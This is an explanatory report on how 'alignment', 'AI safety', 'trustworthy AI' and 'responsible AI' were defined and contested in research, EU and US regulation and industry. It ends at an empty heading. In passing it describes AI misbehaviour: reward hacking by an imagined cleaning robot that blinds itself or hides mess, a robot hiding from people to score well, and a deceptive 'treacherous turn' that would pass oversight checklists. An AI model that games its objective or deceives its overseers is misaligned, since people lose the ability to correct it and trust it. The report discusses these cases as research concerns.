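In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that the meanings of "alignment" can conflict as well as cause confusion. For each use of the word, they ask what people are trying to align, and with what.

| Ideal | What people want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behaviour | The developer's intentions |
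| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside moral standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of a future AGI or superintelligence | Goals that do not lead it to take over |

They place InstructGPT in the first row. A recommender system that maximizes clicks, as its designers intended, could meet the first ideal but fail the second by dividing its users into hostile groups. Christian's biased parole tool could fail both.

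Jha and colleagues' main example of a conflict is work to stop language models from making things up. This makes a model more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and a competent model with bad goals is more dangerous than an incompetent one. The objection is weaker for a model that is too weak to threaten anybody, and a model that reports facts accurately may also be easier to supervise. Jha and colleagues claim only that the improvement may be undesirable without specific countermeasures.

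They recommend that researchers say which ideal they are pursuing and distinguish it from whatever stand-in they measured in an experiment. They also suggest separate conferences and reviewers for the different ideals. A specialist in parole tools would then not have to judge a paper on superintelligence, but a professor who took up alignment to improve a chatbot would be less likely to meet anyone worried about extinction.

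## How AI safety became a broad term

"AI safety" began to take on a broader meaning before "alignment" did. In 2014 Muehlhauser recommended a version of the term "AI safety" to MIRI as a name for work on superintelligence. By 2016, researchers at Google and elsewhere were also applying "AI safety" to problems such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

### A letter that avoided the word

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and soon afterwards it issued an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and adds that they "must do what we want them to do". It mentions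 "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence, and it does not use the word "safety".

People who disagreed about whether AI could end humanity could still sign the letter, because they agreed that AI should do what they wanted. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Muehlhauser signed, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and the head of the chip company Nvidia. The institute eventually counted more than 11,000 signatures.

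Others soon added what the letter had left out. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants and said he had signed because "AI safety is important", according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter was about AI "developing beyond human control".

The research agenda attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), discussed such a possibility, but only in its second half. It divided the work into "short-term" and "long-term" priorities. The short-term list included forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, privacy, autonomous weapons, and liability for self-driving car crashes. It also included technical work on verification (checking that engineers have built a system right) and validity (checking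 that they have built the right system). For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by emptying its dirt container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again, but the requirement should have been a clean floor.

The long-term priorities concerned machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Such machines would be harder to verify, because engineers may have to check a program that rewrites itself many times. Russell and colleagues argued that some research was justified even if such machines were unlikely, as long as the chance was not negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. A computer scientist could therefore work on the first list and leave the second to others.

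### The cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that made this position easier to hold. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It describes five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

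- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess with something it can't see through.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the office staff about every object it finds.
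- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is a bad experiment.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned its job in one kind of place and works in another. If it has never seen a pet before, it may try to wash the office dog with soap.

The problems with the vase and the hidden mess arise because the designers gave the robot the wrong objective. With the wrapper and the phone, the designers can recognise the right answer but can't practically provide it often enough. In the last two cases, the objective may be correct, but the way the robot learns causes the problem.

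These problems are harder than the examples suggest. Designers could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else it might damage. They could instead penalise it for any change to the office, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A more careful rule would compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless, for example if the robot is holding one end of a heavy box.

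Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, measures how precisely an agent can control what happens next. A robot that can press a button to cut off electricity to a million houses scores only one bit, because it has only two choices. The penalty might even lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

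People who think superintelligence is a fantasy can work on preventing side effects, and so can people who fear it, since a much more powerful machine that ignored side effects could do far more damage. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sets no minimum for the harm, so the definition covers everything from a broken vase to the end of humanity.

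Amodei and colleagues avoided the second kind of example because they thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) described most previous discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and called the paper's five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

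*Concrete Problems* placed MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a "futurist community" doing related work. It also listed privacy, fairness and the deliberate abuse of AI as related to safety rather than part of it, so its use of "safety" was much narrower than today's. It broadened the term only by including small accidents as well as large ones.

### What the definition blurred

Later writers did not always notice that *Concrete Problems* had set the extreme scenarios aside. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) introduces AI safety as a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from AGI. In the next sentence it calls *Concrete Problems* the landmark paper, and it later explains side effects with the robot and the vase. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that the field is about either AGI or household robots.

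The word "accident" also covered very different failures. One robot might wash a dog because it doesn't know any better, while another might hide when people come near so that they can't tell it about new messes. The second robot is acting against people's wishes in order to score well. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 classification, the first failure would probably count as an accident, and the second as misalignment if the robot knew what it was doing. Ordinary testing is much more likely to reveal the first failure than the second.

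Some failures are not accidents in the paper's sense. *Concrete Problems* sorts failures by where in the technical design something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches each of three problems from the original paper to a real case and looks for aspects that such frameworks don't adequately address. In the cleaning robot's case, these might be that the building's owner buys the cheapest model, ignores the cleaners who say it is dangerous, and has nobody to inspect it. Improving the robot's objective function would then deal with only part of the problem.

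### Krueger's explanation

Krueger believes that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and deliberately broadened it to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash", in order to make their concern respectable. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. He thinks this partly worked. At the British government's AI Safety Institute, where Krueger was a founding research director, his counterpart Yarin Gal called his own work "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety". The broad name had brought together two people who might not otherwise have applied to the same institute, but people could no longer tell from it that Krueger was worried about extinction.

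His account fits Muehlhauser, who in 2014 openly chose words for their effect on officials and researchers. It is less certain as an account of *Concrete Problems*, which gives a different reason for discussing vases. The paper argues that practical problems would be more productive to study and would grow more important as AI improved. The respectability may have been welcome too, but the paper doesn't say so.

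*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) describes AI safety as having started with alignment and the fear of AGI. On its account, the field then expanded into subjects such as technical AI governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to outside critics who objected that it was too homogeneous and paid too little attention to AI's effects on society.

For a while, people used "short-term safety" and "long-term safety" to keep the subjects apart. Krueger dislikes these labels because they grouped research on fairness with research on car crashes, although the two groups of researchers had almost nothing to do with one another, and because they implied that any threat to human survival was a long way off. Bristow and colleagues, writing from a more neutral position, also object to the labels. They argue that discrimination will be around for the foreseeable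 future, and that calling it short-term may suggest that the people who care about it are short-sighted. They add that "long-term" lets its users congratulate themselves on their foresight, even though a failure to control AI might cause serious harm within a decade.

### Longer names for a narrower problem

Krueger says that "AI existential safety" became popular as a way to resist the dilution of "AI safety". *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* defines AI safety as reducing the risk of negative impacts from AI, and AI existential safety as reducing the risk of existential catastrophes from AI.

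One forum user complained that listeners shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which often meant the safety of self-driving cars. Online communities also used "community safety" to mean dealing with harassment. Another user thought the association with cars did little damage, because making a car extremely reliable is useful practice for making anything else extremely reliable. Researchers at the leading laboratories had mostly moved on from cars to chatbots anyway.

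The second user objected more generally to inventing new names, arguing that a word can't reliably mean catastrophe and also be popular unless the idea that AI may cause a catastrophe is popular. Until then, anyone who adopts the word without accepting the idea will use it for something milder. The user expected even "catastrophic risk" to come to describe events that kill dozens of people. Some companies had already weakened "alignment" in this way by using it for making a chatbot more knowledgeable.

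"AI notkilleveryoneism" was an attempt to find a name that nobody could water down, and companies are unlikely to use it to advertise their chatbots. A critic of the movement credits Yudkowsky with the campaign to replace both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with it. A March 2023 post on the website of MIRI (2023) described a neglected "class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the older term in brackets.

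The word was clumsy, which protected its meaning but limited its use. Within weeks, someone objected in a LessWrong post that it "sounds dumb". *The goal of alignment* calls it a "recent amusing proposal" and accepts it for one part of existential safety, the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone, but its author usually prefers a longer description, such as working out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us. The critic who had credited Yudkowsky complained that hardly anyone had adopted the new word, which left the movement without a name its own members accepted. Outsiders who called it "AI safety" were told off for using the wrong term.

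Another objection is that "notkilleveryoneism" overstates the fear of some people, who may expect a misaligned AI to take power but leave most people alive. "AI existential safety" covers this case because existential risk is not limited to extinction. It is the better term for a research programme, even if it is easier to shorten.

### Safetywashing

A broad name attracts people who want the credit without doing the work. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) compared this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. The oil company Chevron, for example, spends very little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California but has spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl's example from AI was a new company that planned to train models to operate all software with a programming interface. The company called this the "safest path to general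 intelligence", apparently because it involved collecting feedback about what people want.

Scholl knew the company only from its website and admitted that its plan might have merits he had missed. He also acknowledged that greenwashing can do some good. A hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels still saves water, even if it cares mostly about its water bill. A commenter on *Safetywashing* pointed out that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018, so both groups had a word for the same suspicion about companies. Another commenter proposed that researchers include a questionnaire, the "X-Risk Sheet", in any paper they claim reduces existential risk.

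Scholl's charge of misleading people is difficult to prove. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked a question they could answer with measurements, whether researchers' safety tests measure anything different from general ability. If a larger model automatically gets a better safety score, its maker can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, possibly without realising it.

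They did this in three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread.
2. They calculated the one weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.
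3. They ranked the models by this score and again by a safety test, and calculated how closely the two orders agreed (the Spearman correlation). If five models finish in the same order except that the top two change places, the correlation is 90 percent. A negative figure means that the more capable models tend to be less safe.

For alignment, Ren and colleagues used two well-known tests. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 questions. The correlation with general ability was 62 percent for Chatbot Arena and 79 percent for MT-Bench, and the correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. The researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low and concluded that both tests mostly measure ability.

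They compared these figures with the average correlation between pairs of their ability tests, which was 67.5 percent. Chatbot Arena falls slightly below that. The comparison also makes the alignment tests look more like ability tests than they are, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test. The combined score accounts for 71 percent of the variation, so the ability tests must correlate with it at roughly 84 percent. MT-Bench comes close to this, but Chatbot Arena evidently measures something else as well. The 26 models also ranged from very small to very large, which makes differences in size show up more clearly than they would among the best models of a single year.

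Still, the result weakens the case for calling a chatbot safer because people prefer its answers. People prefer competent answers, as OpenAI's contractors did when they ranked InstructGPT's outputs. These two tests are unlikely to detect a dangerous failure that would remain after a model became more capable.

In their study, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues proposed to define AI safety in machine learning as a set of research goals that experiments can separate from general improvements in capability. This would narrow the term without mentioning extinction. A better camera that prevents a car from hitting pedestrians makes the car safer, but work on it might not count as safety research under this definition, because carmakers would want better cameras anyway. A method for reducing discrimination would qualify if discrimination didn't decline simply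 because models got larger. The definition is sensible for deciding which research needs extra money, but it differs from the ordinary meaning of safety.

### Safety for whom

Researchers in AI ethics, who study fairness, accountability and other social effects of AI, had a different complaint about the word "safety". Bristow and colleagues explain that using it only for the risk of extinction implies that biased AI, for example in police work, is not a safety matter for the people it affects. If a program wrongly matches a man's face to an armed robber's, and police come to his door with guns drawn, he is in danger in the ordinary sense of the word, and it would be strange to say that his case falls outside AI safety.

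Some of these critics also think the emphasis on extinction reflects who is worrying. Bristow and colleagues cite the view that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. The critics fear that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms, and that it helps the companies responsible recruit staff. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, several of them objected that it gave too much attention to speculative risks.

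People worried about extinction, on the other hand, think that a single name for all AI risks hides a problem that needs its own methods. An auditor can check a hiring program for bias by comparing how it treats equally qualified men and women, but that kind of check would not reveal a machine preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn. Bristow and colleagues report the worry that focusing only on the harms of existing algorithms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

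Both arguments are right, since the word "safety" applies to the man at the door, but researchers who study treacherous machines need a term that excludes cases like his. They could let "AI safety" cover both and say "existential safety" when they mean the narrower subject. That would settle the dispute about the word but not the one about money, which depends partly on how likely uncontrollable machines are. According to Bristow and colleagues, one side expects that people will eventually be able to build them if technology continues to develop, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also tend to differ in their values, with one giving most weight to the number of people affected, including future generations, and the other to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

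Bristow and colleagues nevertheless want people to stop describing the field as two camps. They call their own descriptions of the camps caricatures and point out that views also differ on many other questions, such as whether openly released models are dangerous and whether AI will soon do most paid work. Both camps generally think technology companies neglect ethics, and they support many of the same regulations. Dividing opinions into two sets makes it easier for people to stereotype their opponents. A researcher who fears extinction and also campaigns against biased policing can explain each camp to the other, but Bristow and colleagues think such people become rarer as the division becomes more fixed.

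This advice is useful to someone chairing a meeting. It is less useful to a funder choosing between an audit of police software and a study of deceptive AI systems, because the two projects may compete for the same grant even if the applicants get along.

A shared name does not ensure that researchers work together, either. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in "AI Safety & Ethics", which they treat as one community. They sorted respondents by whether their work was mainly technical, sociotechnical, normative or about governance, because some disciplines fit neither of the two traditional camps. The technical researchers tended to value studies with human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings both camps together, so their respondents were probably more willing than most to engage with the other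 camp. The division they found is therefore unlikely to result from a sample skewed towards people who avoid the other camp.

### The political cost of breadth

By the mid-2020s, official usage favored the broad meaning of "AI safety." Bo and colleagues describe the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the risks of AI for policymakers. The 2025 edition calls for better records of the harm done by deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and for experiments on how AI manipulates people. Krueger cites the report's contents as evidence that "AI safety" covers much more than extinction, although many people still use the term as shorthand for that risk.

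Because the term "AI safety" had become so broad, people who feared that AI would cause human extinction faced opposition from accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and from AI ethics researchers. According to Krueger, each group mistakes them for members of the other. He says the Trump administration and some technology interests then tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used the connection to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction.

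Krueger thinks this was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models. OpenAI, for example, tested InstructGPT for social bias. A politician who disliked that work could reject "AI safety" as a whole without discussing whether a machine might escape its makers' control. Krueger adds that bias could have concerned both parties, since later studies found that language models were biased against conservatives.

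He takes a side in this argument and doesn't try to measure how many people the association persuaded. He isn't sure how well the tactic has worked, but he says it led some people to rename their work "AI security".

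## Trustworthy and responsible AI in regulation and industry

While researchers argued about what "safety" included, the European Commission adopted the term "trustworthy AI". In June 2018 it set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethical guidelines. The group made trustworthy AI its goal, and AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives largely commercial reasons. The group argued that people won't use AI they can't trust, and that Europe will then miss the economic and social benefits. It hoped that ethics would inspire "a unique brand of AI", and it wrote of "Trustworthy AI made in Europe".

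"Trustworthy AI" describes a good product, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had chosen their terms to draw attention to a danger. The group assumed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks overall, so officials who wanted to promote AI could support the guidelines as easily as those who wanted to restrain it. The Commission also had an administrative motive, because several member states had begun to write their own ethical principles. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), by the lawyer who coordinated the group, explains that a company selling across the single market would not have known which principles to follow.

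### Seven requirements

The final version appeared on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on the draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The group added robustness because a badly made system can do harm even if everyone involved means well. It then set out seven requirements, which the right-hand column below applies to the hiring program from the start of this report.

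| Requirement | What the group asked for | In a hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and somebody oversees the system | A recruiter can overrule a rejection |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan | Staff can read the applications themselves if it breaks down |
| Privacy and data governance | The data are good, and only those with a legitimate reason can see them | The vendor can't sell applicants' details |
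| Transparency | People know they are dealing with a machine and can get an explanation | A rejected applicant learns what counted against her |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to disabled people | It doesn't rank women lower, and it works with a screen reader |
| Societal and environmental well-being | It benefits everyone, including future generations, and takes other living beings into account | The employer considers how much energy it uses |
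| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress | An applicant can appeal |

These are properties of a product in use, and the companies that develop or deploy it are responsible for providing them. The group turned them into a list of questions, tested the list with volunteers from June to December 2019, and published a revised version in July 2020. Companies use the list to assess themselves. The guidelines were also voluntary, with no penalty for a company that answered every question badly.

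Some of the requirements can conflict. To find out whether the hiring program is biased against an ethnic group, the employer may have to record applicants' ethnicity, which a strict view of privacy would forbid. A program that can explain its decisions may be less accurate than one that can't. The draft told developers to document such trade-offs but did not explain how to resolve them.

The seven requirements also don't help much in deciding whether to build a particular system at all. Some members had wanted the guidelines to answer that question.

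### The missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the group's few ethicists. In *No red lines*, he told the journalists Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, originally had the job of listing things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and proposed examples such as research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are machines. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document.

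Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, had made sure that the "red lines" were removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 experts from companies and three from lobbying associations, together half of the 52 members. Ten represented consumer and civil rights organisations.

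Metzinger and Pachl both lost this argument, and neither is a neutral witness, but the December draft fits what they described. It still includes all four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that the members could not agree how concerning they were. The AI HLEG also gave arguments on both sides. It warned that autonomous weapons could start an uncontrollable arms race, but said they might also reduce collateral damage, for instance by sparing children. It said that facial recognition raised strong legal and ethical concerns where the law did not clearly warrant it, but was sometimes desirable for catching fraudsters. These passages do not show that some members had wanted outright bans.

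### Ethics washing

Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", meaning that companies hold ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) quotes and endorses the charge. He had helped Metzinger with passages that the group did not use. In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani extends the charge to academic work on AI ethics funded by technology companies, which she regards as an obvious conflict of interest.

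There is some evidence of delay. The group's second task was to recommend policies, including possible laws, but it paused that work in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter rules. The delay was short, however. The group had promised the recommendations for May 2019 in its draft guidelines, and it published them on 26 June.

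The group had also written that its guidelines were no substitute for regulation, and Smuha says it added the practical questions so that companies could not turn their support into "an empty PR-exercise". Ethicists in the group remained suspicious. When the Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether it had used the ethicists as a fig leaf. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021. The guidelines may have delayed that law or helped the Commission decide what to put in it.

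Metzinger described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject. He praised their basis in European fundamental rights but thought the substance on long-term risks and concrete applications had been destroyed. He proposed that universities and civil society take the discussion back from industry and, according to Times Higher Education, that the EU spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics.

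### From guidelines to law

Other bodies quickly adopted the word. In May 2019, six weeks after the guidelines appeared, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, agreed on principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". These cover much the same topics as the guidelines, including human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. The OECD's experts had been working at the same time as the Commission's, so the shared word came more from both groups of officials wanting the same kind of term than from copying.

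The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system is:

- valid and reliable;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST, an engineering body, put validity and reliability first, as the basis for the other qualities of trustworthy AI. For example, there is little point in auditing a hiring program for much else if it can't predict who will do the job well. NIST's framework, which is also voluntary, left out the environmental and social benefits that the Europeans had required of every system, and it let each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

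The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes in its first article, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Its preamble cites the seven principles of the EU's expert group on AI. The Act turns several of these principles into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many hiring programs. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and security.

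The Act also contains prohibitions, which partly restore Metzinger's red lines. It bans social scoring that treats people unjustifiably or disproportionately badly. It restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. In most cases, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine. But the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as autonomous weapons.

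These duties are the best evidence against the charge that trustworthy AI was only for show. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, and no regulator has comparable powers over a company whose model fails to share human values. Officials could write such rules because somebody had already broken "trustworthy" down into things an inspector can check, such as whether the hiring company keeps logs. Companies will be penalized for failing those specific requirements, not for being untrustworthy in general. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the high-risk duties apply later.

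### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Metzinger objected to the term itself. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that an unscrupulous government with good, robust AI would behave badly more effectively. He concluded that the term's real purpose was to develop future markets, with the ethical debate as elegant decoration.

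The example is a good one, and it resembles the worry that an aligned system can serve a murderous owner. It is a stronger objection to the robustness condition than to the group's whole definition, which also requires AI to be lawful and ethical. The group's draft included trust in the laws that govern AI and the companies that sell it, as well as in the AI itself, and Smuha also applies the three conditions to the people and processes involved in a system. A regulator could therefore call the unscrupulous government's AI untrustworthy because of the government, but this is hard to see from the phrase "trustworthy AI", in which the adjective describes only the AI.

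Metzinger did not object to the commercial idea itself. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, he said that Europe had already lost the technology race with America and China in some areas, but that trustworthy technology might be its selling point if people could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds. He called the basic European idea exactly right.

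Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), argue that EU law wrongly treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Experts and officials decide whether a risk is acceptable, usually with a yes or a no. But trust comes in degrees, changes with experience, and depends on what people think of the institution that uses the system. Someone who has had bad dealings with a welfare office may distrust its new program no matter how many assessments the program has passed. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions, Laux and colleagues concluded that the EU was overselling its ability to produce trust by regulation.

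They also point out that trust doesn't always match trustworthiness. People may refuse to use a good diagnostic program, or rely on a bad one because it carries an official mark. The second mistake is more worrying when a law aims to encourage the use of AI. But legislators can hardly avoid deciding which risks are acceptable. They already do this for cars and medicines, and most people don't take a car's safety certificate as a reason to trust the dealer. Much of the trouble comes from calling the result "trustworthy" instead of "approved".

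### Responsible AI at Microsoft

Companies have mostly preferred the term "responsible AI", which describes the people who make a system rather than the system. In practice, it means a set of principles, a procedure for applying them and staff to run the procedure. Microsoft, for example, built all three early and described them publicly.

Microsoft's six principles for responsible AI are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Its Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes the company's internal rules and reviews "sensitive uses", which are projects that could affect somebody's legal status or chances in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A team selling a hiring program would therefore have to submit it for review. In June 2022 Microsoft published its internal rulebook, the Responsible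 AI Standard, and announced that it would withdraw features that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces.

A separate ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped engineers put the principles into practice. Microsoft cut the team to about seven in an October 2022 reorganisation and dismissed the rest in March 2023, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The dismissals came a month after the company added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. One former member told Platformer that product staff would read the principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job had been to show them.

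Microsoft replied that it was still committed to responsible AI and had increased its spending on it. The Office of Responsible AI survived, and two months later the company counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, many of whom also had other jobs. It has since published annual reports on this work. These facts could reflect a real commitment, or a company that kept the people who write rules but lost some of those who argued with engineers. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the principles are Microsoft's own and nobody outside the company can enforce them. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a regulator can at least ask to see the hiring program's documents.

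### Where loss of control fits

None of the lists includes a machine that resists its makers. The nearest entries, human oversight and robustness, assume that the system lets people oversee it, or at least that it fails in the ways machines ordinarily fail. An employer can satisfy the oversight requirement by giving a recruiter a button to overrule the hiring program. A machine preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn would give the recruiter no reason to press the button, and might do better on the checklist than a non-deceptive program with a few faults.

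The AI HLEG's draft has a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", such as artificial consciousness and AGI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that such an AGI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". In another, it warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and need rights. The group thought these scenarios possibly very unlikely, but serious enough to be worth some research, and it noted that the subsection had been "highly controversial" among its members.

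Very little of this reached the final version. Smuha calls AGI the most blatant example of disagreement, both within the group and among the people who commented on the draft. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The group kept a short paragraph on long-term risks and moved the examples to a footnote, where it noted that many members considered them unrealistic. If this account is right, ethicists did more than companies to keep the loss of control out of trustworthy AI, so the charge of ethics washing doesn't explain why it was left out. The members disagreed, as people in AI ethics already had, over whether talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harms.

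Later texts covered the subject again, though seldom under the word "trustworthy". When the OECD revised its principles in 2024, it asked for ways to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The preamble to the AI Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but only among the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate rules. In 2025, Microsoft likewise wrote a separate framework for its most capable models, covering weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and called it a frontier framework.

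### "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the words "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" in its title. "Safe" suited people who wanted developers to test powerful models before release, "secure" suited officials who worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, and "trustworthy" suited campaigners for civil rights, consumers and workers. The order's eight principles addressed all three groups. The White House promised testing in the first principle, support for workers in the third, and action against discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare in the fourth. It also wrote that Americans could "trust AI to advance civil rights" only with proper accountability.

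The order also used "responsible" throughout. It opened by saying that responsible use of AI could help to solve urgent problems, while irresponsible use could worsen fraud, bias and unemployment. It declared that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it, and the data behind it. That describes a biased hiring program well, but not a misaligned machine, which may reflect nobody's principles. Yet the order defined a class of powerful models partly by their potential for "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It listed this with chemical weapons and cyberattacks among serious risks to security, the economy and public health.

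The order assigned much of the practical work to NIST, giving it 270 days to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". These were to include a companion to NIST's risk framework for AI that generates text and images, and procedures for tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The same guidelines could thus serve people worried about either bioweapons or biased lending.

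A coalition under one title can also be ended all at once, as happened when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. GovTech's *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader* reports that three days later he signed a replacement calling for American dominance in AI and for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The head of one advocacy group said that federal agencies had already frozen their work on AI policy. Experts had expected the new administration to focus less on discrimination and more on cybersecurity and the workforce, so supporters of "secure" had less to lose than supporters of "trustworthy".

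Trump had used the word "trustworthy" himself in his first term, when he signed a December 2020 order called *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. In 2025 his officials cited guidance from 2020 as something to build on. They objected to some of the topics that had since been grouped under the word, not to the word itself. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. It did not ask NIST to abolish the framework, which predated Biden's order and did not depend on it. A policy analyst told GovTech at the time that state governments could also keep using the guidance from the revoked order.

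By June 2026, a new White House order on advanced AI had "innovation and security" in its title, but neither "safe" nor "trustworthy". "Trustworthy" has lasted better in Europe because it is in the first article of the AI Act. A president can revoke an order quickly, but removing the word from the Act would require a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

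## Frontier AI as a policy category

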